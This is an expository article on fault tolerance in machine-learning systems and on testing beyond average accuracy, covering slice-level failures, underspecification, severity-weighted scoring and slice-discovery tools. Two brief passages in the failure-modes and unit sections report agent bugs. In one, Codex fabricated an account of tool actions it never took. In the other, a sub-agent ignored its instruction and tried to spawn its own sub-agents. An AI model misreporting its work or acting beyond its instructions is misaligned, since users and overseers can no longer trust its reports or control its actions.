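# Fault tolerance of individual components in machine-learning systems, and how to test it beyond average accuracy

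## What counts as a fault, a failure and a unit in a machine-learning system

A machine-learning system is a computer system in which at least one part learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Ordinary code prepares that part's inputs and acts on its outputs, other models and tools may supply it with information, and chips do the arithmetic. Any of these parts, including the learned one, can go wrong. Fault tolerance is the system's ability to keep delivering the required output when one of them does, and engineers have worked on it for conventional computers since the 1960s. Learned parts are usually tested for accuracy, the share of right answers on a set of examples. Accuracy is a poor guide to fault tolerance because developers measure it with every part working, and because a high average can hide bad results on particular kinds of input.

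### How a neural network computes and writes text

Most learned parts today are neural networks. A network consists of layers, and each layer of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a further constant, the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function φ:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which goes to the next layer. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, but activations are computed anew for each input. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the prediction.

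Training sets a network's weights. A program runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the gap, and repeats this many times. Developers keep some labelled examples out of training and use them as a test set to measure how the network does on new inputs. People usually quote the accuracy on this test set, and 99% accuracy means an error rate of 1%.

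A language model is a network that works on text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network scores every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. The network first processes the prompt's tokens together, in a phase called prefill. It then produces new tokens one at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it, in a phase called decoding. To avoid repeating work, the software keeps a key-value cache, which stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token at each layer. Each decoding step reuses these numbers, including any that have become corrupted.

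A large program called an inference engine does all this. Its parts include a request parser, a processor that turns prompts into tokens, a manager for memory and the cache, a hardware adapter and a processor that turns tokens back into text (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*). None of these parts is trained, and any of them can contain a fault.

### From fault to failure

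*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the causal chain that most of the field now uses. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service.

Suppose a packing plant sorts tomatoes with a camera and a classifier, and a programmer has swapped the red and blue colour channels in the code that passes photographs to the network. The wrong line of code is the fault. At night the camera switches to monochrome and all three channels hold the same numbers, so the swap changes nothing and the fault is dormant. In the morning a colour photograph of a ripe tomato arrives, and the swap produces an array that describes a blue tomato. That incorrect array is an error. The error spreads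 through the network's layers, and the network outputs "unripe", which is a failure. An error doesn't always cause a failure. A green tomato has little red or blue to swap, so the network's answer would probably be the same as without the fault. Engineers call it masking when later computation absorbs an error and no failure appears.

For the sorting line as a whole, that failure is a fault in one of its parts. The fault causes an error, a wrong entry in the list of tomatoes to eject, and unless something intervenes, the line fails too and ripe fruit lands in the waste. Avizienis and colleagues define the terms recursively, so whether an event is a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

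Sources differ on the order of these terms. In the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an error can be a human mistake and a fault is the form that mistake takes in the software, so the error comes first. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows this usage but notes that the terms vary between standards and domains.

### Fault tolerance and its neighbours

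Fault tolerance means avoiding failures in the presence of faults, so the output stays correct even though the fault remains. A classifier that scores 99% but drops to 40% when one stored number changes is accurate but has very little fault tolerance. Robustness concerns disturbances from outside the system. In machine learning it usually refers to how much small changes to the input affect the model's behaviour, as Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues define it in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023). Reliability is continuity of correct service, which engineers usually express as a probability. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2019) defines dependability similarly, as the probability that a model succeeds under specified operating conditions. Resilience is the least precisely defined of these terms. Most writers use it to mean recovery, often from disturbances that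 the designers did not foresee.

Work on neural networks adds the concept of graceful degradation, which *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) distinguishes from fault tolerance. In the paper's terms, a fault-tolerant network keeps working properly when some of its components fail, whereas a gracefully degrading one gets worse in a controlled way as the damage grows. The two are easy to confuse in practice. If damage lowers accuracy from 99% to 98.5%, the network is fault-tolerant only if someone has decided that 98.5% is enough.

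No system tolerates every fault, so a claim of fault tolerance needs a fault model, the stated set of faults that a test or a protection assumes can occur. If the packing plant takes three photographs of each tomato and uses the majority result, it can tolerate a patch of glare in one photograph but not the swapped channels, which spoil all three in the same way. Avizienis and colleagues note that, in computers generally, identical copies help against hardware that breaks independently, but a persistent design fault is present in every copy, so tolerating it takes separately designed versions. They rate a technique by its coverage, the probability that it works given that a fault of the assumed kind has occurred. Coverage in actual use can be far lower than estimated if the faults that occur are not the ones in the model.

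### The ways a component can fail

A component can crash, which means that it stops and stays stopped. It can omit one answer and carry on with the next request. It can answer too late. Or it can deliver a wrong value on time. (A missing answer may also be deliberate, where a component has a rule for declining doubtful inputs. Machine-learning researchers call that abstention. An answer that goes missing by accident is an omission.)

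Crashes, omissions and late answers are easy to catch, often with just a timer. Wrong values are also easy to catch if they are gibberish or out of range. A silent failure, meaning a wrong output that looks normal and raises no alarm, is much harder to catch. Retrying, switching to a spare and calling a human operator all depend on detection, so a silent failure triggers none of them. Avizienis and colleagues use "silent failure" in an older and nearly opposite sense, for a failure in which no output arrives at all. They call a plausible wrong value a content failure without a warning signal.

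Bug trackers give some idea of how common silent failures are. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied 255 bugs in four projects for running or building agents. An agent here is a language model run in a loop with a program called the harness, which carries out the actions the model requests, such as editing a file, and returns the results. Of the bugs, 108 were silent, 71 crashed the session, 34 put a visible error message in the output, and the other 42 were endless retries and hangs. In one silent case, the coding agent Codex gave a fluent account of starting an application, opening the browser's developer tools and observing the network request. The user had never granted access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls.

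These proportions do not carry over to software in general, because the sample contains only bugs that a particular model response triggered. They also vary considerably within the sample. In Codex, 56 of 82 bugs were silent, but in LangChain, a framework for building agents, only 5 of 47 were silent and 37 were crashes. Most of the 929 inference-engine bugs that Liu and colleagues examined also caused crashes, though over 35% showed up in other ways. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 reported silent errors in such engines, and the most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid while benchmark scores fell. All these counts probably understate silent failures, because they include only bugs that somebody noticed and reported.

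### Why a learned component strains the terms

In conventional software, a fault is typically a line of code, and an output is right if it meets the specification. Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) gives the example of a function that returns the next calendar date. One wrong date is a bug, even if the function gets 99% of dates right.

The tomato classifier can misbehave without any error in its code. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), which catalogues faults that developers meet in practice, starts by observing that bug-free code can still produce a misbehaving network if the learning parameters are badly set or the training set is unrepresentative. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) therefore recognises that a bug may be in the data, the learning program or the underlying framework. Whatever its origin, a training fault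 has effects spread across the weights, and inspecting them does not help much. In *Orchestrating the Development Lifecycle of Machine Learning-Based IoT Applications*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2019) note that the hidden layers between input and output let a network model complicated relationships but also make those relationships harder to see. Developers usually repair a training fault by retraining the model on additional data instead of editing a line of code.

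The specification is also only partial. Kästner argues that people use machine learning because they cannot write down the rule. They use labelled examples instead, which specify the correct output only for the inputs they contain. Some tasks don't even have labels. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that perception in an automated car has a ground truth, such as whether an obstacle was there, but planning has none. An engineer can judge a planned manoeuvre only by its quality or by its distance from a desired policy.

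### One wrong image from a 99% accurate classifier

Suppose the plant has repaired the colour channels. The contract requires at least 98% accuracy, and the classifier labels 9,900 of 10,000 held-out photographs correctly. One of the 100 it gets wrong shows a ripe tomato, which it labels "unripe". Is the classifier faulty?

*Machine Learning Testing* gives the broadest definition of a bug, which is any imperfection that causes a discordance between existing and required conditions. Ghamizi and colleagues observe that in classification this makes every mismatch between prediction and label a bug. They argue that correctness is not an absolute requirement for such models, so bugs are tolerable while their proportion stays within statistical limits. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) treats a misclassification as a failure that does not necessarily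 imply a bug. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) reasons similarly, on the grounds that no statistical model can guarantee 100% accuracy. Kästner would drop the term "model bug" and ask whether the model is good enough for its purpose. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a classifier that misclassifies some inputs can also count as not having failed, because the standard defines failure by reference to performance within specified limits, and 99% accuracy meets a specified minimum of 98%.

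Under the 2004 scheme of Avizienis and colleagues, the classifier failed when it gave the tomato the wrong label, because its service was incorrect on that occasion. The failure was caused by a fault, even if that fault is only presumed. It counts as a failure even though the classifier met its contract, because they judge failure by what the system is for and accept that the written specification may itself be defective. But they also call a system dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. This plant accepts one wrong label in a hundred, so the classifier is still dependable.

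Road-vehicle standards call such cases "functional insufficiencies". ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, where a part deviates from its specified behaviour, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains are either gaps in the specification or limits of technical capability. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives misclassification by an object detector as an example. An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it, such as bad weather or an obstacle of unusual appearance. The wrong label would count as an error under ISO 26262 because it differs from the true value, even if nothing malfunctioned. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also consider how long an error lasts, which all the single-image definitions miss. A car that fails to detect an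 obstacle in one camera frame can compensate by braking harder a moment later, but if the miss persists from frame to frame, the car hits the obstacle.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) grants that many experts would call misclassification a feature of machine learning, but warns that presenting it as inevitable can get in the way of assigning blame. The lenient readings can also get in the way of finding faults. If the plant's 100 wrong outputs have nothing in common, searching for a cause is probably wasted effort. But if 60 of them show one striped variety that somebody mislabelled in the training set, the mislabelling is a fault that the plant can find and remove, even though the classifier still meets its 98% requirement. One wrong image isn't enough to tell these situations apart. Whether a wrong output indicates a failure or a fault depends on what the requirement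 covers (each tomato, each variety or the whole crop) and on whether the wrong outputs share a cause.

### Where to draw the unit

A unit is the smallest part that a test examines, or makes fail, on its own. Components contain further components, and Avizienis and colleagues stop subdividing where further structure can't be seen or is of no interest. The tester therefore chooses what to treat as a unit, and this choice affects what can serve as the oracle, the means of deciding whether a test output is correct.

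| Unit | Example of a fault | Possible oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Weight or neuron | A flipped bit in a stored number | The same network without the fault |
| Layer | A chip routine that rounds incorrectly | A trusted implementation of the same layer |
| Whole model | Mislabelled training images | Labels of a held-out test set |
| Surrounding code | Swapped colour channels | A written specification |
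| Tool or agent | A search tool with an outdated index | Tool-call records, or the final state of the files |

To find out what a neuron in the middle of a network should output, a tester has to run an undamaged copy of the network on the same input. Tests of individual neurons therefore detect departures from the trained behaviour but miss errors that were already in it. A labelled test set can show that a model was badly trained, but it provides little information about where in the network the problem is.

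Safety engineers also have to separate components because different standards can apply to them. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's state of charge, places the model under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Non-AI pre-processing code falls under ISO 26262, even when both belong to the same AI system. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) divides the system below the model into framework, toolkit, platform and infrastructure layers.

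In *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022) distinguish tests of the model alone, tests of its interaction with other components, and tests of the whole system. The interaction tests matter because some faults don't belong to any single unit. In one of the Codex bugs that Chen and colleagues describe, the harness started a sub-agent with a copy of its parent's conversation and an instruction to treat the next message as its own task. The model ignored the instruction, continued in the parent's role and tried to start its own sub-agents. Inspecting only the harness or only the model would not have revealed the bug.

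## How an average score hides a failing part

The packing plant's contract requires 98% accuracy over the whole crop and does not mention varieties. Suppose that striped tomatoes make up 2% of the crop, and that the classifier gets half of them wrong but is right on 99% of the other tomatoes. The plant still meets its contract. The overall score could even rise while the classifier gets worse at striped tomatoes.

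### Accuracy as a weighted sum

A slice is a subset of inputs that share a stated property, such as showing a striped tomato. If n slices cover the test set without overlapping, the overall accuracy A is

A = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ

where pᵢ is the share of test inputs in slice i and aᵢ is the accuracy on that slice. For the plant, A = 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9802, or 98.02%.

Now the plant retrains the classifier. Accuracy on striped tomatoes falls to 30% and accuracy on the rest rises to 99.5%, so A = 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.995 = 0.9811. On a test set of 10,000 photographs the change looks like this:

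| | Photographs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 200 | 50% | 30% | 100 | 140 |
| All others | 9,800 | 99% | 99.5% | 98 | 49 |
| Total | 10,000 | 98.02% | 98.11% | 198 | 189 |

The other tomatoes outnumber the striped ones 49 to 1, so overall accuracy rises even if a gain of half a point on them comes with a loss of 20 points on the striped variety. For the same reason, a system with 99% overall accuracy can still get every input wrong in a slice that holds 1% of the inputs or less.

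A slice can also correspond to a physical part. If the plant runs fifty cameras with equal traffic and one lens fogs up, that camera's photographs are a 2% slice, and the total can hide the fogged lens just as it hid the striped variety.

The shares come from the test set and don't measure anything about the classifier. In a week when striped tomatoes make up 20% of the harvest, the retrained classifier would score 85.6% with the same weights.

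In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to OpenAI's consumer health tool and asked how urgently each patient needed care. Thirty of the cases had one correct answer, and each ran in 16 variants. The tool was right in 35.2% of 128 non-urgent responses, 93.0% of 128 semi-urgent ones, 76.9% of 160 urgent ones and 48.4% of 64 emergencies. Its overall accuracy was 318 of 480, or about 66%, which is more than 10 percentage points from its accuracy in any of the four groups. The overall figure also doesn't estimate how often the public gets good advice, because it weights each group by how many cases the doctors wrote at that level of urgency.

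The 48.4% is itself an average over only four cases covering two conditions, and 28 of the 33 wrong outputs concerned asthma. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the tool underestimated the urgency in none of 128 responses. Pooling both sets would raise the emergency score to 83%. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four emergency cases. Those models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses when they had to pick a letter, as in the original test, and in 50% when they answered reworded versions in free text. All of those free-text answers still recommended care the same day.

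Larger samples show smaller gaps in the same direction. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares chatbots on 150 responses each to respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable triage level in 84% of the 50 high-risk responses and 91% of the others. Grok 4.1 did so in 62% of the high-risk responses and 82% of the others.

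### Borrowing the unit test

Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, argue that the usual average gives equal weight to examples, contexts and types of mistake that are not equally important. If people appear in only a few test images, a model's mistakes about people hardly change the score. A test of stop-sign detection normally ignores whether there are pedestrians or cyclists in the picture, although a missed sign matters far more when there are. The average also counts mistaking a person for an animal the same as mistaking a cat for a dog, and, for a self-driving car, it penalizes misclassifying a pedestrian no more than misclassifying a can on the street.

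Rostamzadeh and colleagues propose testing learned models the way programmers unit-test software. In unit testing, a programmer isolates a small piece of code and checks it against cases with known right answers. Developers of learned models would write test cases for particular behaviours, including rare ones. They would rank the cases by how bad a failure would be where the model will be used, test again once the model is connected to other components, and publish the results. The idea has precedents, such as a 1986 proposal to evaluate language systems on both a random sample of sentences and a second set that expressed one meaning in many different wordings. Rostamzadeh and colleagues think such tests fell out of favour because statistical methods did so well in the 1990s.

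The paper presents an argument and no experiment, and its analogy with software testing is limited. Nobody can separate the handling of pedestrians from the rest of a network's weights the way a programmer can separate a function from a program, so the tester isolates a behaviour but still tests the whole trained model. A software test also normally has to pass every time, whereas a behavioural test of a classifier needs a pass mark and enough cases to measure against it. The proposal does prevent the trade-off in the table above. If striped tomatoes have their own test, 49 fewer wrong outputs on other varieties cannot offset 40 more on the striped ones.

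### Slices that nobody has labelled

Someone who already suspects that a model fails on striped tomatoes can easily write a test for them. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a harder case, in which a labelled category contains distinct subgroups that nobody has recorded. They call this hidden stratification. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, and a model may handle one kind much worse than the other.

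One way to find a failing subgroup is "schema completion", in which an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for a hip-fracture detector. Its overall sensitivity, the share of real fractures it found, was 0.981, but its sensitivity for the 38 subtle fractures was only 0.900. This method can reveal failures only in subgroups the expert thinks to list.

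In "error auditing", an expert looks for patterns in a model's wrong outputs. Here, a radiologist audited how a widely copied network for chest X-rays handled pneumothorax, or air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The radiologist noticed that many of the cases the model missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set for drains and found that about 80% had one.

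The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Guessing would give 0.5. The model had apparently learned to recognise the treatment. It did worse on patients without a drain, who need it most because they are in much more danger.

The third way was to have an algorithm group the images, which partly recovered the drain pattern but did not separate the subgroups in a set of bone X-rays. (Later researchers have developed many such algorithms.)

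Chest drains no longer seem to be the main problem for at least one commercial pneumothorax detector. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, checked Fujifilm's CXR-AID against CT scans at a Tokyo hospital. Chest drains were present in 45% of the pneumothoraces the software detected and 42% of those it missed, though with only 38 missed cases, the comparison could fail to show a moderate effect. Most of the missed pneumothoraces were small. Sensitivity was 61.0% overall, but 97.4% for large pneumothoraces and 44.9% for small ones.

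Even detailed records can fail to label important groups within the data. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. Overall accuracy was 0.87, but it ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex, race and camera position. An algorithm then sorted the test images into 15 groups without using the records, and accuracy across those groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92.

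In one group, mostly men with a high body-mass index, the classifier's accuracy was 0.89, higher than its overall accuracy, but its sensitivity was 0.10. Few people in the group had an enlarged heart, so the classifier was usually right even though it almost always predicted "no" and missed nine in ten of those who did. A tester who split the data into the right groups but checked only accuracy would have passed the classifier on this one.

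The most extreme figures call for caution because the algorithm used the classifier's own predictions to form the groups. A group made up mainly of "yes" predictions will almost automatically have high sensitivity and many false alarms, and the worst group, at 0.61, is one of these. But Bissoto and colleagues also found differences between groups that they could not explain from the records. Two groups had similar profiles, with support devices such as tubes visible in the images, yet their sensitivities differed by 24 points.

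### Equal scores, different models

The retrained tomato classifier lost 20 points on one slice while its overall score barely changed. Retraining can cause such a change even with the same data and code. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data. The model the developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, including the network's starting weights.

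D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same code, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so by the usual measure they were interchangeable. The researchers then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Sampling noise can't account for that spread, since with 50,000 test images it would produce a standard deviation of only roughly 0.2 points.

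The fall in the average is unsurprising, because pixelated images are hard. The spread is the evidence for underspecification, because all 50 copies would have done about equally badly if the training data had determined how the network should treat coarse images. A developer could not have used ordinary accuracy to pick out the better copies beforehand, because it was only weakly correlated with accuracy on the corrupted images, and the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero. Even on ordinary images, two copies with the same score gave different answers 16% of the time.

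The size of the effect depends on the type of stress. For altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A larger model pretrained on a much bigger dataset was steadier on pixelated images, at 0.8 points, but had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

The same thing happened with a network intended for real medical use, which detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions differed only in their random starting point for the last stage of training. They agreed closely on images from familiar cameras but diverged more on images from a camera type absent from the training data. That comparison used only 287 images, but the difference was still statistically significant in a test that accounted for the small sample (p = 0.007).

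For anyone testing a component, the practical consequence is that results on slices and stress tests belong to one particular set of trained weights. If the plant retrains, it has to run those tests again, even if the total comes out the same to two decimal places. (Whether one fixed model answers the same question the same way twice is a separate matter.)

### What severity weights repair

An engineer could reply that all this is a complaint about poor test sets. Collect a large one that matches the inputs in use, weight each wrong output by the harm it does, and the average will measure what people care about. The weighted score is then an expected cost:

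C = p₁w₁(1 − a₁) + p₂w₂(1 − a₂) + … + pₙwₙ(1 − aₙ)

where wᵢ is the cost of a wrong output in slice i.

Weighting mistakes by their cost works for the table above. Suppose striped tomatoes sell for so much that a wrong label on one costs ten times as much as on any other. Retraining then raises the cost per 10,000 photographs from 100 × 10 + 98 = 1,098 to 140 × 10 + 49 = 1,449, so the plant would reject the new version. It would do the same for any weight above 49/40, or about 1.2. Weights can also depend on the type of mistake, which addresses the complaint about cats, dogs and people.

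*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical benchmark built from 100 real requests that doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and the scoring gives more weight to more severe mistakes. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained advice with the potential for severe harm, compared with 37% for a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing. More than 80% of the severe mistakes were omissions, such as a necessary test that the system never suggested, so a benchmark that only checked whether each recommendation was sound would have missed most of them.

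Weights can also rightly make a bad slice look less alarming. For example, CXR-AID tended to miss small pneumothoraces, which doctors can often safely monitor without inserting a drain.

A weighted total still lets gains on one slice offset losses on another. The weights only change how large a gain is needed to offset a given loss. If the contract set a minimum for every variety, the plant would have to check each variety separately.

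### What they leave unrepaired

Weighting examples by harm does little to expose failures in slices that nobody knows of, because a total, weighted or not, doesn't show that the wrong outputs share a cause. This is true even though a tester can rate each example for harm without naming any slices, and a representative sample will contain the unknown slices in the right proportion. The chest X-ray test set contained the patients without drains, and the overall AUC was still 0.87.

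The information needed to look for a failing part is often missing too. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with information on age groups. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, try to fill these gaps by predicting properties like age bracket and image quality from the image itself, after calibrating the predictions on a small labelled set. This only recovers labels for properties that somebody has already thought of, so it would not have identified chest drains as a property to check.

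Small slices are hard to measure even when the labels exist. A representative test set of 1,000 photographs contains about 20 striped tomatoes, and if the classifier gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 22 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,400 striped tomatoes, or 120,000 photographs if the set is to stay representative. A better approach is to photograph extra striped tomatoes and correct for their true share when computing the overall score. A high severity weight doesn't help, because it multiplies the noise in the slice's score along with the score.

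Published evaluations often measure subgroup performance too imprecisely to show whether a model fails there. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), the confidence interval for a heart-ultrasound model's balanced accuracy spans 21.1 percentage points for white patients and between 66.6 and 100 points for other groups. A 100-point interval includes every possible score. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tests how subgroup size affects detection by planting a known gap of 0.15 in a subgroup and counting how often a statistical procedure confirms it. The procedure succeeded in about 9% of runs with 5 examples in the subgroup and about 95% with 120. The paper recommends treating a subgroup without a confirmed gap as unresolved, which is sensible because many testers would read the same result as a pass. Combining properties to define narrower subgroups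 makes detection harder. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) studies clinical models that perform similarly overall but disagree about particular patients. It reports that statistical power fell sharply as subgroups became more specific, and that the usual significance test was unreliable at very small sizes.

More data of the same kind cannot reveal a fault that the test conditions never trigger. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, used a collection of bird pictures in which waterbirds usually appear against water. Five trained copies of a small network averaged 92.0% accuracy on waterbirds in front of water. Mansouri then cut out the birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.2% with another water background, so the cutting and pasting did no damage, but it was 40.6% with a land background. The birds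 and the correct answers were the same in both cases, so the network was evidently relying on the water. This collection also contains some waterbirds on land, which a tester could have examined. If it contained none, no weighting of the test pictures could make the score reflect the failure.

Test conditions usually leave out broken parts as well, and the surrounding code in a test may differ from the version that serves users, as in Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025. Suppose a component spends a share q of its working time in some faulty state. The accuracy its users get is

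(1 − q) × A_healthy + q × A_faulty

and an ordinary test measures only A_healthy. To learn A_faulty, someone has to put the component into the faulty state and run the test again.

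## Searching for the inputs on which a model fails

The radiologist noticed the missing chest drains by looking through one network's wrong outputs. Slice discovery automates that kind of search. An algorithm takes a trained model and labelled examples the model wasn't trained on, and returns groups of examples on which the model does worse than it does overall. If the examples have recorded properties, such as variety, camera and time of day, the algorithm can search through combinations of those properties. If the examples are only images or text, it has to group them by similarity.

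### Combinations of recorded properties

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, describe an algorithm for data with recorded properties. A slice in SliceLine is a combination of conditions, such as "variety = striped and camera = 7". Ranking slices by error rate alone would be useless, because any single misclassified photograph is a slice with a 100% error rate. SliceLine therefore scores a slice S on its error rate and its size:

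score(S) = α(e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α)(n / |S| − 1)

Here e_S is the error rate in the slice, e is the overall error rate, n is the number of examples and |S| is the number in the slice. The user picks α, between 0 and 1, to set how much the error rate counts relative to slice size. The full data set always scores 0, and SliceLine returns the K slices with the highest scores above 0.

The choice of α can determine whether SliceLine reports a failing slice. Before retraining, the tomato classifier got 100 of 200 striped tomatoes wrong and 198 of all 10,000, so e_S / e is about 25 and n / |S| is 50. With α = 0.5, the striped slice scores −12.4 and SliceLine leaves it out. With α = 0.95, which Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most of their experiments, it scores 20.6.

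The search starts with single conditions and goes on to pairs, triples and so on. Adding a condition to a slice can never increase its number of examples or wrong outputs, and SliceLine uses this to skip most combinations. It drops any slice below a minimum size (by default 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger), along with every narrower slice within it. "Striped and camera 7" would cover about four of the plant's 10,000 photographs, so the algorithm would never evaluate "striped and camera 7 and night". It also calculates the highest score that a narrower slice could reach, and abandons the branch if that score wouldn't be among the top K found so far.

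These shortcuts never discard a slice that belongs in the top K. One day of advertising data had 192 million rows and 75.6 million possible conditions, but only 209 conditions met the minimum size. A small cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six of them in under 45 minutes. Where many properties were strongly correlated, however, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at combinations of three or four.

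The same kind of search can work on images if they are labeled with properties. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) uses metadata, such as a pedestrian's gender and how much of the person is hidden. *HiBug2* (2025) tags the images using a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text. In both cases, the search can find only failures that the available properties describe.

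### Clusters in an embedding space

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) groups examples without needing recorded properties. It first turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes so that similar inputs get similar lists. For photographs it uses CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, which gives a picture and a sentence describing it similar embeddings.

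Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as if each example came from one of several hidden groups. Each group has a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. The fitting procedure adjusts the groups to maximise

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · [P(yᵢ | j) · P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

where zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the model's prediction and j the group. If γ is 0, this is ordinary clustering by appearance. A larger γ pulls together examples with the same kind of wrong output, such as ripe tomatoes labelled "unripe", even if they look less alike.

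Finally, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks, from a large list of phrases, the one whose embedding best matches the result. For the plant, the subtraction should remove "tomato" and leave "striped".

Nobody has a full list of the slices on which a real model fails, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known answers. In each, a model did badly on a slice because its examples were rare in training, because the label was correlated with something else, or because some training labels were wrong. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It still missed most of the slices, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security. For slices caused by a correlation, sorting the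 examples by true label and predicted label worked better than Domino's mixture model. For natural images, Domino's first-choice phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

A person still has to work out what a slice means. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed slices from an object detector to 15 computer-science students, who described the group on which they thought the detector failed, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then found new images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. Of the descriptions based on Domino's slices, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random misclassified images.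 Only the difference between Domino and random images was statistically significant.

A slice that was easy to sum up was no more likely to lead to a correct description. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the algorithms look for wrong outputs, so a slice might contain the cases of broccoli on pizza that the detector missed but leave out many cases that it found. The three students who saw a given slice all described the same group in only 25% of cases.

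### Concepts and written hypotheses

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, which has no access to how the tested network reached its answer. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to get the descriptions from the tested model itself. They use a concept bottleneck model, which has two parts. The first predicts concepts that people understand, such as a bird's size, and the second computes the label from those concepts alone. A researcher can overwrite a concept and see how the label changes.

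CB-SLICE takes the misclassified examples and overwrites concepts to find the ones that most influence their labels. It clusters the examples by the model's predictions for those concepts. It then overwrites concepts again to find the ones that most affect whether an example belongs to its cluster, and uses these to describe the cluster.

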